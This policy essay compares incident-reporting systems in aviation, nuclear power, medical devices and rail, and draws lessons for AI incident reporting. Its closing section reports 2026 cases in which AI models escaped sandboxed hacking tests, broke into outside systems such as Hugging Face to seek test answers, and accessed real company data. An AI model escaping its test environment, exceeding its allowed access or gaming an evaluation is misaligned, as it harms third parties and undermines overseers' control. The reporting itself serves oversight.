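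Enforcement can weaken as well. Funari (2011), in *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry*, reports that the US aviation regulator took fewer enforcement actions in 1996 than in 1993 and regularly reduced the penalties it imposed on airlines. When a regulator eases off, an industry that learns mainly through it learns less, but companies that can read about one another's failures can still learn something from them.

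Secrecy could also make rules harder to write. US regulators generally have to justify a new rule by the accidents it would prevent. After more than a decade without an accident at a major US airline, the Flight Safety Foundation complained that the standard formula couldn't justify even commonsense changes. The aviation regulator turned to voluntary programs instead. An office holding confidential reports of AI incidents would have the incidents to justify a rule but might not be able to describe them publicly. Critics could reasonably ask for the evidence, as the International Center for Law & Economics did when it faulted the rail bill for requiring new rules without a cost-benefit analysis.

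So a government-only system could teach other developers something, but the office would need to do what the railroad agencies did: employ investigators who can establish causes without relying on the company's first account, send specific recommendations to every developer, and check whether developers followed them. Neither California's law nor the EU's rules require an independent investigation.

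## Case histories of warnings that did not reach those who needed them

A government office or a company can receive a report, understand it and still fail to tell the people who need to know. Official investigators have reconstructed two such failures in detail, one in aviation and one in nuclear power. Journalists uncovered a third, in medical devices.

### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport in cloud. All 92 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that pilots and air traffic controllers had understood the same instruction differently (*Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia*, 1975).

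The controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were about 44 miles from the airport. The captain thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet at once. He noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby route, but decided it didn't apply. The controller expected the crew to follow the chart and stay clear of the ground themselves. The aircraft hit the mountain about 25 miles from the airport, at an elevation of roughly 1,670 feet.

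About six weeks earlier, another crew had also descended too soon on the same approach. They landed safely and realized their mistake only afterwards. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) identifies their airline as United. The crew reported the mistake under a new company program that let pilots report anonymously and promised not to punish them. United investigated, then sent its own pilots a notice warning that a clearance for an approach generally left them on their own, and that they should check the other minimum altitudes before starting down.

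This was almost exactly what the TWA captain needed to hear, but the notice went only to United's crews. United had asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all of them read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A company that checks only with its own staff can easily mistake a widespread misunderstanding for one crew's error.

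Accounts differ on what the FAA heard from United. NASA's newsletter states that the FAA was notified. In *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, Linda Connell, a former director of NASA's aviation reporting system, recalls the FAA answering that it didn't know what to do with the information. The NTSB, which investigated at the time, describes only a contact with the FAA's control tower at Dulles. The NTSB's account is probably the most reliable, and it means that the warning reached the regulator as a local matter.

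Even the local contact might have prevented the crash. United's representative came away believing that controllers would in future give this clearance about 30 miles from the airport. The TWA crew received it at 44 miles, then descended about 5,200 feet over 19 miles, or roughly 270 feet per mile. If they had started down at 30 miles and descended at the same rate, they would have crossed the mountain at about 5,600 feet.

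The FAA had also received more general warnings, one of them from TWA itself:

- In 1967, the US Air Force questioned who was responsible for keeping aircraft clear of the ground during instrument approaches. The FAA replied that it would make controllers include altitudes in approach clearances, but the change it then made didn't require this.
- In February 1970, the FAA's manual for pilots still advised them to descend to the "approach" altitude as soon as possible after a clearance. The FAA deleted this advice in May but didn't mark the change, and some pilots missed it.
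- In July 1970, TWA wrote to the FAA that the confusion could be disastrous. In December, the FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice, which it canceled the following June.

By 1974, the FAA's handbook for controllers contained a rule that could have saved Flight 514. Where the terrain didn't allow an unrestricted descent, controllers had to delay the clearance or add an altitude restriction. But FAA staff and pilots disagreed about when the rule applied. FAA witnesses argued that it didn't cover Flight 514 because the flight wasn't a "radar arrival", a term the handbook didn't define. The NTSB thought controllers should have treated it as one.

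FAA witnesses also testified that they had been unaware of any potential misunderstanding. The NTSB rejected this and listed the FAA's failure to act in time among the contributing factors. One airline's failure to share a lesson therefore doesn't fully explain the crash. TWA knew about the general danger in 1970, four years before the crash killed its own crew, but that knowledge evidently hadn't changed how this captain understood a clearance.

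Confidentiality probably encouraged United's pilots to report their near miss. Witnesses told the NTSB that fear of punishment kept people from reporting unsafe conditions, whereas United's pilots had been promised protection. But that promise covered the crew's identity, so United could still have sent the same notice to every airline without naming anyone.

After the crash, the FAA changed its procedures so that controllers would give altitude restrictions during approaches of this kind, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*. This was close to what it had promised the Air Force seven years earlier. The FAA also began requiring airliners to carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which it regards as the more significant change. This alarm and its successor helped cut the rate of accidents in which pilots fly a working aircraft into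 the ground from one in every 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million. The alarm makes pilots safer even if they have never heard of United's near miss. A regulator can therefore protect a whole industry without circulating case reports, although the FAA imposed this requirement only after a very public disaster.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor system. The pressure fell, as expected in a leak, but confusingly, the water level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure. The operators apparently relied on the rising level and cut back the emergency pumps that were adding water. The mistake had no serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

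Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated. Neither told the utilities that ran similar reactors what their operators should do in the same situation, as the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found. At least three people raised the problem more than a year before the accident:

- An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake.
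- An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote in an internal memo that, at full power, the same event would quite possibly have left the reactor core uncovered and damaged the fuel.
- An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, analyzed how the level could rise while the pressure fell. The analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and a committee that advised on reactor safety.

None of this produced a notice to the utilities.

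On March 28, 1979, a relief valve of the same type stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A control room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They saw the water level rising in the pressurizer and cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and much of the core was uncovered and badly damaged. The commission estimated the cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion, even if the utility could repair the plant.

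The missing lesson was that a rising level in the pressurizer doesn't prove that the reactor has enough water, so operators should leave the pumps running. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had done this, even with the valve stuck open. It also concluded that a warning a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox gave 13 months earlier could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it. Such strong conclusions are unusual, because in most accidents nobody can say with much confidence that one message would have made the difference.

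There were other early signs of trouble besides Davis-Besse. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and that the manufacturer hadn't told its customers about these failures or emphasized them in its training. The commission also found serious failures of communication within and between the companies involved, and a similar problem inside the NRC.

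The commission's findings about these warnings mention no secrecy rule that stopped the NRC from writing to the utilities. The NRC more likely failed to write because it had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system and paid too little attention to small leaks. A small leak at low power that did no harm may not have seemed important. An office that handles AI incidents could make the same mistake if it ranks reports by how much damage the incidents caused. The first developer's model reached the internet but did little harm, so the office might give the developer's report low priority.

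The NRC may have shared some information about the event. Devanney's blog post *TMI Lessons* recounts that the utility sued the NRC for $4 billion for failing to tell it about Davis-Besse, and lost because the court found that the NRC had included the event in a routine monthly listing sent to all plants and didn't have to do more. His summary of the ruling deserves some caution because it comes from a blog. If it is right, the utility could have known that something had gone wrong at Davis-Besse, but probably not that the operators there had misread the water level. A short entry in a list may satisfy a legal duty to inform without showing anyone what to do differently. The brief description that California requires under SB 53 could have the same weakness, even if the state did pass it on.

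### The FDA's hidden device reports

For about 19 years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran a system much closer to government-only reporting. Makers of medical devices normally had to report injuries and malfunctions to a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and researchers search for signs of dangerous products. Under an exemption called alternative summary reporting, some manufacturers could instead send these reports to an FDA database that outsiders couldn't see.

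The program covered about 100 devices, and deaths still had to go into the public database, according to Kaiser Health News. Its journalists exposed the program in March 2019 and counted at least 1.1 million hidden incidents since 2016. After the FDA published the records, *Five things found in the FDA's hidden device database* (Lupkin, 2019) reported a full total of 5.7 million over two decades, an average of about 780 a day (5.7 million ÷ 20 ÷ 365). FDA staff can't have investigated each of these in any depth. An office that collects serious AI incidents should receive far fewer, so it would have less excuse for not investigating each one.

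Surgical staplers are the best-known example. Surgeons use them to cut tissue and seal it in one step, and a stapler that fails to seal can cause massive bleeding or infection. A person quoted by MassDevice told Kaiser Health News that staplers malfunctioned so often that they were an "easy pick" for the program, which kept reports out of public view. MassDevice reports that manufacturers filed only 18 public reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2011 and 79 in 2018. According to Kaiser Health News, fewer than 100 stapler injuries were added to the public database in 2016, while the FDA accepted nearly 10,000 stapler reports into the hidden one.

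The FDA later counted more than 110,000 stapler malfunctions or injuries from 2011 to 2018, of which more than 56,000 were malfunctions hidden from the public, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public*. That leaves about 54,000 public reports, or almost 7,000 a year, which doesn't fit with 18 reports in one year and 79 in another. The sources probably count different products or different kinds of report. But even by the FDA's count, which implies that a smaller share was hidden, doctors who searched the public database would have missed about half of the reported problems.

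An FDA official defended the program as being for issues that were already "well-known", Kaiser Health News reported. This is a reasonable argument in principle, since the thousandth report of a familiar fault adds little to the first 999. There is even some evidence for it. A surgeon named Kwazneski, whose story Shaw Local (2019) carried, surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. (Counting colleagues makes the problem look more common than it would if each surgeon reported only personal experience.)

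However, a surgeon could know that staplers sometimes fail without knowing how often, or whether one model fails more than another. A surgeon who had seen one malfunction and looked it up in MAUDE might have found only a few dozen others that year and put it down to bad luck. The partial public record was arguably worse than none, because it looked complete. It resembles the biased sample Denrell warned about, except that here the regulator had agreed to remove the failures. Kwazneski himself hadn't known about the exemption and thought it "seemed like a cover-up".

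Readers of California's annual summary will at least know that it draws on confidential reports, whereas many doctors did not know that the hidden FDA database existed.

After the investigation appeared, the FDA quickly promised to review the safety of staplers. Researchers asked it to release the reports on all the other devices too, but Kaiser Health News reported that the agency's commissioner had no immediate plans to do so. By July 1, 2019, the FDA had nevertheless published the database and announced the end of the program. It had already had the stapler reports for years, so only the publicity was new. No one knows how many patients would have been spared if surgeons had seen the reports earlier, so the case is weaker evidence than Three Mile Island that secrecy caused harm.

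### How closely the cases match government-only reporting

| Case | Who knew | Who was not told | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWA 514 | United and the Dulles tower; the FAA knew of the general problem | TWA's pilots, about United's near miss | Six weeks | 92 deaths |
| Davis-Besse | Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC | Other utilities, about what operators should do | 18 months | Severe damage to the reactor core at Three Mile Island |
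| Hidden device reports | Manufacturers, each about its own devices, and the FDA | Doctors, researchers and patients | About 19 years | Continued use of staplers whose problems were partly hidden |

United's near miss mainly illustrates a failure to share information between companies. A duty to report it to the FAA might have helped, but the FAA's handling of the earlier warnings isn't encouraging. Unlike the letters from the Air Force and TWA, United's report would have described an actual crew on an actual approach, which might have been harder to set aside than a general complaint about terminology.

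Davis-Besse is the closest match to the AI example in who needed the lesson. The other utilities had equipment from the same manufacturer and could run into the same problem, just as the second developer bought its test network from the same supplier. But unlike an office forbidden by law to share individual reports, the NRC was apparently free to warn them. Under such a law, even an official who recognized the danger would have to pass it on another way, such as through a general instruction.

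The FDA program's design is the closest match to government-only reporting, because the agency deliberately kept individual reports from the public. But those harmed by this secrecy were the manufacturers' customers rather than their competitors. A closer AI parallel would be a hospital or bank that runs an AI agent and never hears that the same model has repeatedly exceeded its permissions elsewhere. The debate about government-only reporting mostly concerns whether developers can learn from one another, but the companies that use their models may need the information just as much.

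The failures to pass on lessons in the NRC and FDA cases may not be due to the regulators alone. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, outside both the manufacturer and the regulator, had worked out the problem, but the analysis still didn't reach the other utilities. TWA's letter of 1970 didn't protect the airline's own crew either. Wider access alone wouldn't necessarily have been enough for either lesson to reach the people who needed it.

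### Why such cases can't give a failure rate

We can't use case histories like these to estimate what share of warnings a typical regulator fails to pass on. Suppose, for example, that two regulators each receive 100 serious warnings. Every warning they pass on prevents an accident, and one in ten of those they don't pass on leads to a disaster.

| Regulator | Warnings passed on | Warnings not passed on | Expected disasters | Disasters that followed an unshared warning |
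|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| Careless | 10 | 90 | 9 | 100% |

Investigators of the disasters will find an unshared warning behind every one, whichever regulator was in charge. The careful regulator's 90 successes leave nothing to investigate. NASA admits the same difficulty with its aviation reporting system. Its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes the number of accidents prevented as unknowable.

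A missed warning usually looks more obvious afterwards than it did at the time. After Three Mile Island, the commission knew which kind of warning to look for. An NRC official reading reports in January 1978 would have had to pick out the same warning from among many others, most of which presumably never led to anything. That doesn't excuse the NRC, since one of its own officials did spot the danger.

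To estimate how often warnings fail to get through, researchers would have to start from the warnings instead of the disasters. The FDA's records might make this possible. Researchers could check, for each of the roughly 100 devices in the program, whether the agency warned doctors or demanded a redesign while the reports were hidden. If it did so for 80 of them, staplers would be an exception, but if it did so for only five, the case against relying on a government office would be much stronger.

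### A confidential warning that worked

Successful warnings are occasionally recorded. Pilots flying over the California desert complained that the mirrors of a solar power plant were shining blinding light into their cockpits, even though the FAA had approved the plant. They reported this in confidence to the aviation reporting system that NASA has run since the aftermath of the TWA crash. According to AOPA, the system issued a safety alert, and the pilots' concerns also reached the California Energy Commission. The mirrors were eventually repositioned, and the complaints died down. AOPA mentions no accident caused by the glare, so the warning seems to have arrived in time.

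This problem was easier to solve than a confusing instruction or a misleading gauge because the glare came from one place. Moving the mirrors protected every pilot, including those who had never heard about the glare. Some AI incidents may be similar. If several developers report escapes through the same supplier's test network, a government office could get the supplier to fix the configuration for all its customers, which would protect even developers that had not read the reports. A flaw in how developers train their models is more like the problem at Davis-Besse, because each developer would have to understand it and change its own practice.

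NASA's system also differs from government-only reporting because it publishes many of the reports it receives, with identifying details removed. Connell told the story of the mirrors to show why the system was needed, so the story, like the disasters, was not chosen at random.

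## Confidential reporting systems that pass lessons on

The pilots reported the solar plant's glare in confidence, but the people who could move the mirrors still heard about it. US railroads and nuclear plants also have systems that protect whoever reports a problem and tell other operators what happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the insurance proposal, recommends a similar voluntary database for AI incidents. The aviation, rail and nuclear systems all have a good reputation, but the evidence that they collect and circulate useful reports is much stronger than the evidence that they prevent accidents.

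### Aviation: NASA receives the reports

The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others who have seen a hazard or made a mistake. The FAA pays for the system, and NASA runs it. The FAA started its own program in May 1975, but the FAA can suspend the license of a pilot who admits an error. NASA, which has no such power, took over within a year.

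According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. The top part, the identification strip, has the reporter's name and address.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They look for hazards that need a quick warning and group reports about the same event.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details.
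4. NASA returns the strip as proof that the reporter filed, removes everything else that could identify someone, and destroys the original.
5. If the analysts chose the report for full analysis, the finished account goes into a public database.

NASA has to phone the reporter before it removes the name from the report, because nobody can ask the reporter anything afterwards. If the form were fully anonymous, reporters wouldn't have to trust NASA, but NASA couldn't ask them to clarify a vague report.

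NASA removes the names of companies as well as people, according to a NASA presentation (2021). It keeps the reporter's story, with standard codes that let readers search for similar events. It can also keep the location if that is part of the hazard. For example, a 2023 NASA notice about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport would have been useless without the airport's name.

A pilot who reports promptly also gets some protection from penalties. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot reported within 10 days, broke the rule by mistake, and has had no other violation in the past five years. Crimes, accidents and incompetence don't qualify. The FAA may not ask NASA for anything that might reveal who was involved, and NASA may not volunteer it.

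NASA shares the lessons from reports. If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer. NASA also publishes excerpts from reports in a monthly newsletter, which had about 33,200 email subscribers in 2023. Anyone can search the database, and people ran more than 2,100 searches a month. An airline can therefore read how another airline's crew misunderstood a clearance, the kind of information TWA's pilots needed in 1974.

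Most reports don't lead to an alert. By the end of 2023, NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA has no authority to make anyone act on an alert. According to ASRS figures, only 24% to 36% of alerts and notices drew a response each year from 1999 to 2006. The response rate may not match the share of problems fixed, since recipients could fix a problem without replying or reply without fixing it.

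NASA gives examples of useful responses. Los Angeles airport answered that its markings met the standards but could be hard to see in bad weather, so it would repaint and enlarge them and move them closer to the runway. In another case, two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, in which aircraft circle while they wait, and the FAA agreed to correct the charts. These are good repairs, but NASA chose the examples, and nobody knows whether either problem would have caused an accident.

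### What two million reports can't show

The number of reports has grown from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023. Heavier air traffic, the online form and the reports that now arrive through airlines' own safety programs probably explain much of the growth. The promise of confidentiality can't explain it alone, because NASA has made that promise since 1976. But pilots' trust in the promise may have grown as they saw NASA keep it.

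The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. Reports of a particular problem can increase because it has become more common, because more aircraft are flying, or because a newsletter has reminded people to report it. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to know how many times the problem went unreported.

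Flying has become much safer since 1976, and NASA's reporting system may well have helped. NASA credits it with a large part in the 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. But aircraft, training and warning equipment improved over the same years. All US airlines also gained access to the system at the same time, so there is no similar group of airlines without it to compare them with. A researcher could instead compare hazards. If NASA's alerts work, a hazard should cause fewer incidents after an alert than a similar hazard that analysts noticed but didn't send an alert about.

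### Railroads: a neutral recipient and a local team

Railroad workers had another reason to keep quiet about mistakes. Under a 1908 federal law, injured workers can sue their railroad for damages, but they have to prove negligence and get less if they were partly to blame. Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, note that this gives each side a strong financial reason to blame the other, which makes it harder to discuss openly why something went wrong.

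The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) responded with a system modelled on aviation's. The FRA ran trials with four railroads, the first of which joined in 2007. A worker reports a near miss to a neutral agency, at first the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and now NASA. The agency combines reports about the same event, phones the worker if it needs more detail, and removes the names. It then sends the account to a review team at the worker's own railroad, made up of managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector. The team asks "why" repeatedly until it has traced the causes, then sends senior managers its recommended changes.

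The railroad agrees not to discipline a worker for an eligible event, and the FRA agrees not to penalize the railroad for it. The FRA inspector on the team reads the account but may not discuss its details elsewhere. Injuries, crimes and accidents above the FRA's damage threshold ($11,300 in 2022) don't qualify.

NASA gives the railroad's team more detail than it gives the public. According to *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), the team receives a key to some of the details NASA removed from the account, mostly about the location on the track. This is a sensible compromise, because the team can't repair a faulty signal without knowing where it is, but other railroads can learn from the account without that information.

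Confidentiality also makes the system slow. NASA normally holds a report for at least 30 days so that managers can't easily connect it with a recent event, and processing can take up to 90 days. When a hazard is urgent, NASA can warn the railroad within about five days.

### Did accidents fall?

Ranney and colleagues followed each trial for five years. The railroads had asked for confidentiality, so the evaluation identifies them only by number.

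| Site | Measure | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments from human error per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 to 2.87 (down 41%) | Similar site at the same railroad: 2.15 to 2.35, not statistically significant |
| 2 | Derailments per month from damaged switches | 0.80 to 0.56 (down 30%) | Months with little use of the system at the same site |
| 3 | Yard derailments per month | 3.2 to 2.6 (down about 20%, not statistically significant) | None |
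| 4 | Derailments per year | 22 to 15 (down 32%) | Areas outside the trial: 391 to 234 (down 40%) |

Derailments fell by 32% at Site 4, but they fell by 40% where the system didn't operate, so the evaluators rightly concluded that it had no effect at Site 4. Site 3 had a smaller fall and no comparison site, so its result is weak evidence.

Site 1 has the best evidence, because derailments fell there and not at the comparison site. However, its derailment rate had been more than twice the comparison site's, so some of the fall could be regression to the mean. This is less of a concern than it would be after a single bad year, because the baseline covered three and a half years.

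The explanation at Site 2 was unusually simple. A train that runs through a switch set the wrong way can damage it, and the next train may derail. Crews had sometimes tried to repair the damage themselves to avoid punishment. Once they were protected, they told their managers, who sent someone qualified to fix it. After allowing for heavier snowfall during the trial, the evaluators estimated that derailments were about 50% lower in months when the system was in active use. But whatever disrupted reporting in the other months, such as a dispute or staff turnover, might also have made the railroad less safe.

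The evaluators also chose a different measure for each site, based partly on what people there thought had improved. This makes sense if the sites work on different problems, but it raises the chance of finding an improvement somewhere.

More importantly, the evaluation tests whether a railroad can learn from its own near misses once its workers feel safe enough to report them, not whether it can learn from other railroads' near misses. During the trials, accounts of individual near misses went only to the railroad where they happened, and the plan was for other railroads to see only overall trends.

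### Does protection bring in more reports?

The rail trials provide better evidence on this question than the growth of the aviation system does. At Sites 1 and 2, the share of surveyed workers willing to submit a report rose from about half at the start to 83% by the end. In Site 1's own safety records, recorded incidents in a category made up mostly of damaged switches rose from about 0.3 a month to 2.8 later in the trial. The evaluators attributed the increase to better tracking, but a manager who saw only the totals might have thought that the railroad was becoming less safe.

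At Site 4, willingness to report fell from 82% to 62%. Of the unwilling workers, who could give more than one reason, 55% said reporting was too much bother, 29% feared punishment, and 23% didn't think anything would change. The site had disciplined a worker over an offense related to a report, and the worker lost six months of work. Evidently, a site has to keep its promise of protection in the first few disputes if workers are to remain willing to report.

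But Site 4 also received more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Many had too little detail to be useful, because workers filed them mainly to avoid discipline. The review team at one passenger railroad told auditors of a report that read, in full, "I was speeding." Protecting workers from discipline can therefore increase the number of reports without producing more lessons.

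Follow-up calls don't always fill the gaps in a report. NASA officials said in March 2022 that 73% of rail reports over the past year had needed a call and that about 60% of those calls succeeded, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. That left about 29% of reports (0.73 × 0.4) with gaps that NASA had wanted to fill. Metro-North, a passenger railroad near New York, also uses confidential interviews. When the railroad already knows who was involved in an event, its review team invites that worker to an interview, and union members ask the questions. The manager who runs the program says this can turn a one-sentence report into a full analysis.

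### From one railroad to the rest

Other railroads can now read individual accounts. In 2021, NASA opened a public database of rail near misses with the names of workers and railroads removed. It held more than 17,500 reports by September 2022. NASA also sends alerts and newsletters to participating railroads.

Wider sharing may have led one of the system's most successful members to leave. Site 1 later withdrew, partly because it didn't believe a national database would protect the identity of the site and its workers. Its derailments had fallen by 41%, so it presumably left despite the safety benefits. The railroad could still learn from its own near misses, but others would no longer hear about them.

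As of August 2022, 23 of nearly 800 railroads took part in the federal reporting system, and they employed about 23% of eligible workers. None of the seven largest freight railroads was among them. Of the 14 railroads outside the system that GAO interviewed, 10 said they already had something similar of their own. Internal systems can help a railroad fix its own problems, but they don't pass information about those problems to other railroads. By 2026, one of the largest railroads was trying out the federal system. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examines how that railroad set it up but doesn't yet report its effect on accidents.

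GAO also found that railroads outside the system missed some of its information, because not all the newsletters were on a public website and participating railroads shared their success stories only with one another. The FRA agreed to improve how this information was shared.

At least one lesson spread between railroads. After several reports about similar events, a railroad created a training exercise in which workers act out real near misses while colleagues watch and comment. Multer and colleagues report that other railroads adopted the exercise with the FRA's help. This is vicarious learning in the ordinary sense, and it took training that other railroads could use and the FRA's help in introducing it, as well as a database.

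There is still no good evidence that sharing of this kind reduces accidents. Multer and colleagues found lower accident rates at railroads inside the system than at those outside it in some cases, but not consistently over time. They couldn't separate the system's effect from that of other safety measures. Most railroads didn't formally track whether their changes had worked. Of the 232 corrective actions the evaluators classified, only 15.5% were engineering changes, such as safer equipment. Most of the others were new procedures, training, signs or reminders, which depend more on people continuing to pay attention.

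### Nuclear power: sharing among peers

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. INPO is the clearest example of peer-only sharing, because its members exchange detailed accounts that the public can't read.

Plants send INPO information about equipment failures and operating mistakes. INPO's staff pick out the important events, analyse the causes, and send all members a report with recommendations. The reports can name the plant. After workers at Davis-Besse found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, INPO named the plant in the title of its report. Engineers elsewhere could then call their colleagues at Davis-Besse and ask what to look for.

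INPO then checks whether plants have acted. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants visits each site, inspects its work and reviews its response to earlier recommendations. INPO rates each plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees described a private annual meeting where chief executives learned one another's ratings. A poor rating embarrassed an executive in front of peers and could raise the company's insurance costs. The book's title refers to the industry's belief that a serious accident at any plant could threaten every other plant.

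Rees argued that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power to close plants. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the company that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

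INPO has defended its confidentiality in court. It gave the NRC copies of its event reports on condition that the agency keep them private, and a public interest group sued to obtain them. INPO argued that plants would be less frank if the public could read the reports. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them. The case shows how strongly the industry believed that secrecy encouraged candour, but it didn't measure the effect. INPO has never operated with open reports, so there is no earlier period to compare with.

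INPO works on a much smaller scale than the aviation system. The United States has had roughly 100 reactors for most of INPO's history, and INPO has usually issued only a handful of its most important event reports each year. An engineer can read them all, and an inspector can check what a plant did about each one, which would be impossible with 100,000 reports a year.

Safety at US reactors improved greatly after 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980, and fewer than one a year two decades later. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators got better training and control rooms. Every utility joined INPO at about the same time, so, as with aviation, there is no comparison group. INPO keeps the plants' ratings confidential too, so outsiders can't easily use them to look for one.

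INPO's checks also missed serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant. The industry had known for years that leaking boric acid could corrode steel, but the damage went unnoticed until only a thin layer of stainless steel was holding back the reactor's cooling water. Even when a system circulates named accounts and inspects every plant, a company can fail to apply a known lesson to its own equipment.

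### How these systems differ from government-only reporting

| System | Who receives the report first | What the recipient removes | What other operators can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | NASA | Names of people and companies | Individual accounts, alerts and newsletters |
| Rail | NASA, then the railroad's own review team | Names of workers and railroads; some locations in the public version | Individual accounts since 2021; alerts and newsletters for members |
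| Nuclear | INPO | Details withheld from the public; plants' names can remain | Individual accounts with recommendations |
| Government-only | A public authority | The whole account | Nothing, or totals if the authority publishes a summary |

In all three systems, other operators can learn what happened in a particular case. Advocates of government-only reporting can cite these systems as evidence that protection encourages people to report, but not that an industry can learn without seeing the reports.

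The aviation and rail systems keep reports of near misses confidential, while serious accidents go through separate channels, often with a public investigation. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires confidential reports of the most serious AI incidents and leaves out most near misses. The aviation record therefore offers little support for keeping serious AI incidents secret.

Most reports to NASA come from individuals, who fear losing a license or a job. A company that reports an AI incident has to worry about lawsuits, customers and competitors, and a waiver like the one that spares pilots a suspension wouldn't address any of these. INPO is a closer parallel because its members are companies, but most US utilities had regional monopolies when they founded it, so they could help one another without losing customers.

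A legal duty to report can reach companies that would never volunteer. The largest freight railroads stayed out of the federal reporting system for years, and the Federal Railroad Administration could only try to persuade them to join. A mandatory system could still copy what voluntary systems do after receiving a report, with a neutral body that questions the company, removes its name and sends the account to everyone else.

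None of the evaluations compares operators that received individual accounts with operators that received only totals. The opening of the rail database in 2021 might make such a comparison possible. Researchers could check whether accidents involving hazards that appear often in the database fell faster than other accidents after it opened, especially at railroads whose staff used it. They would have to allow for the pandemic, which disrupted both rail traffic and reporting just before the database opened.

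## What AI developers did after one another's disclosures in 2026

Accident statistics can't show whether a railroad checked its own track after reading about another railroad's wreck, but at least one similar case among AI developers is well documented. In July 2026, Anthropic learned that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test, searched its own records for similar incidents, and found three it hadn't known about. Both companies published dated accounts, so readers can trace what Anthropic learned from OpenAI and see where the lesson came late or was wrong.

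### From OpenAI to Anthropic in nine days

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but the company apparently didn't know whose agent it was. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover what its own models had been doing. The next day, it connected them with the break-in. It told Hugging Face and, on July 21, the public.

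The models had been taking a test of hacking skill in an environment without internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that they found previously unknown flaws in the software around them, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. This first account was brief. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full technical report on August 26.

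Anthropic didn't wait for the details. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

- **July 23:** Anthropic began to review the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that a model had reached the internet.
- **July 24:** It had identified three incidents.
- **July 27:** It notified Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, and tried to reach the three organizations whose systems its models had entered.
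- **July 30:** It published an account and encouraged other AI labs to do the same kind of review.

Anthropic carried out a look-back review, in which a developer searches its own past records for incidents like one it has heard about. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have had internet access. Six of these had led to unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

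Anthropic searched for a day or two and found incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. It mainly needed a reason to look and a rough idea of what to look for. A detailed account of OpenAI's escape wouldn't have helped the search much, because OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier, while Anthropic's had used a connection that someone had left open.

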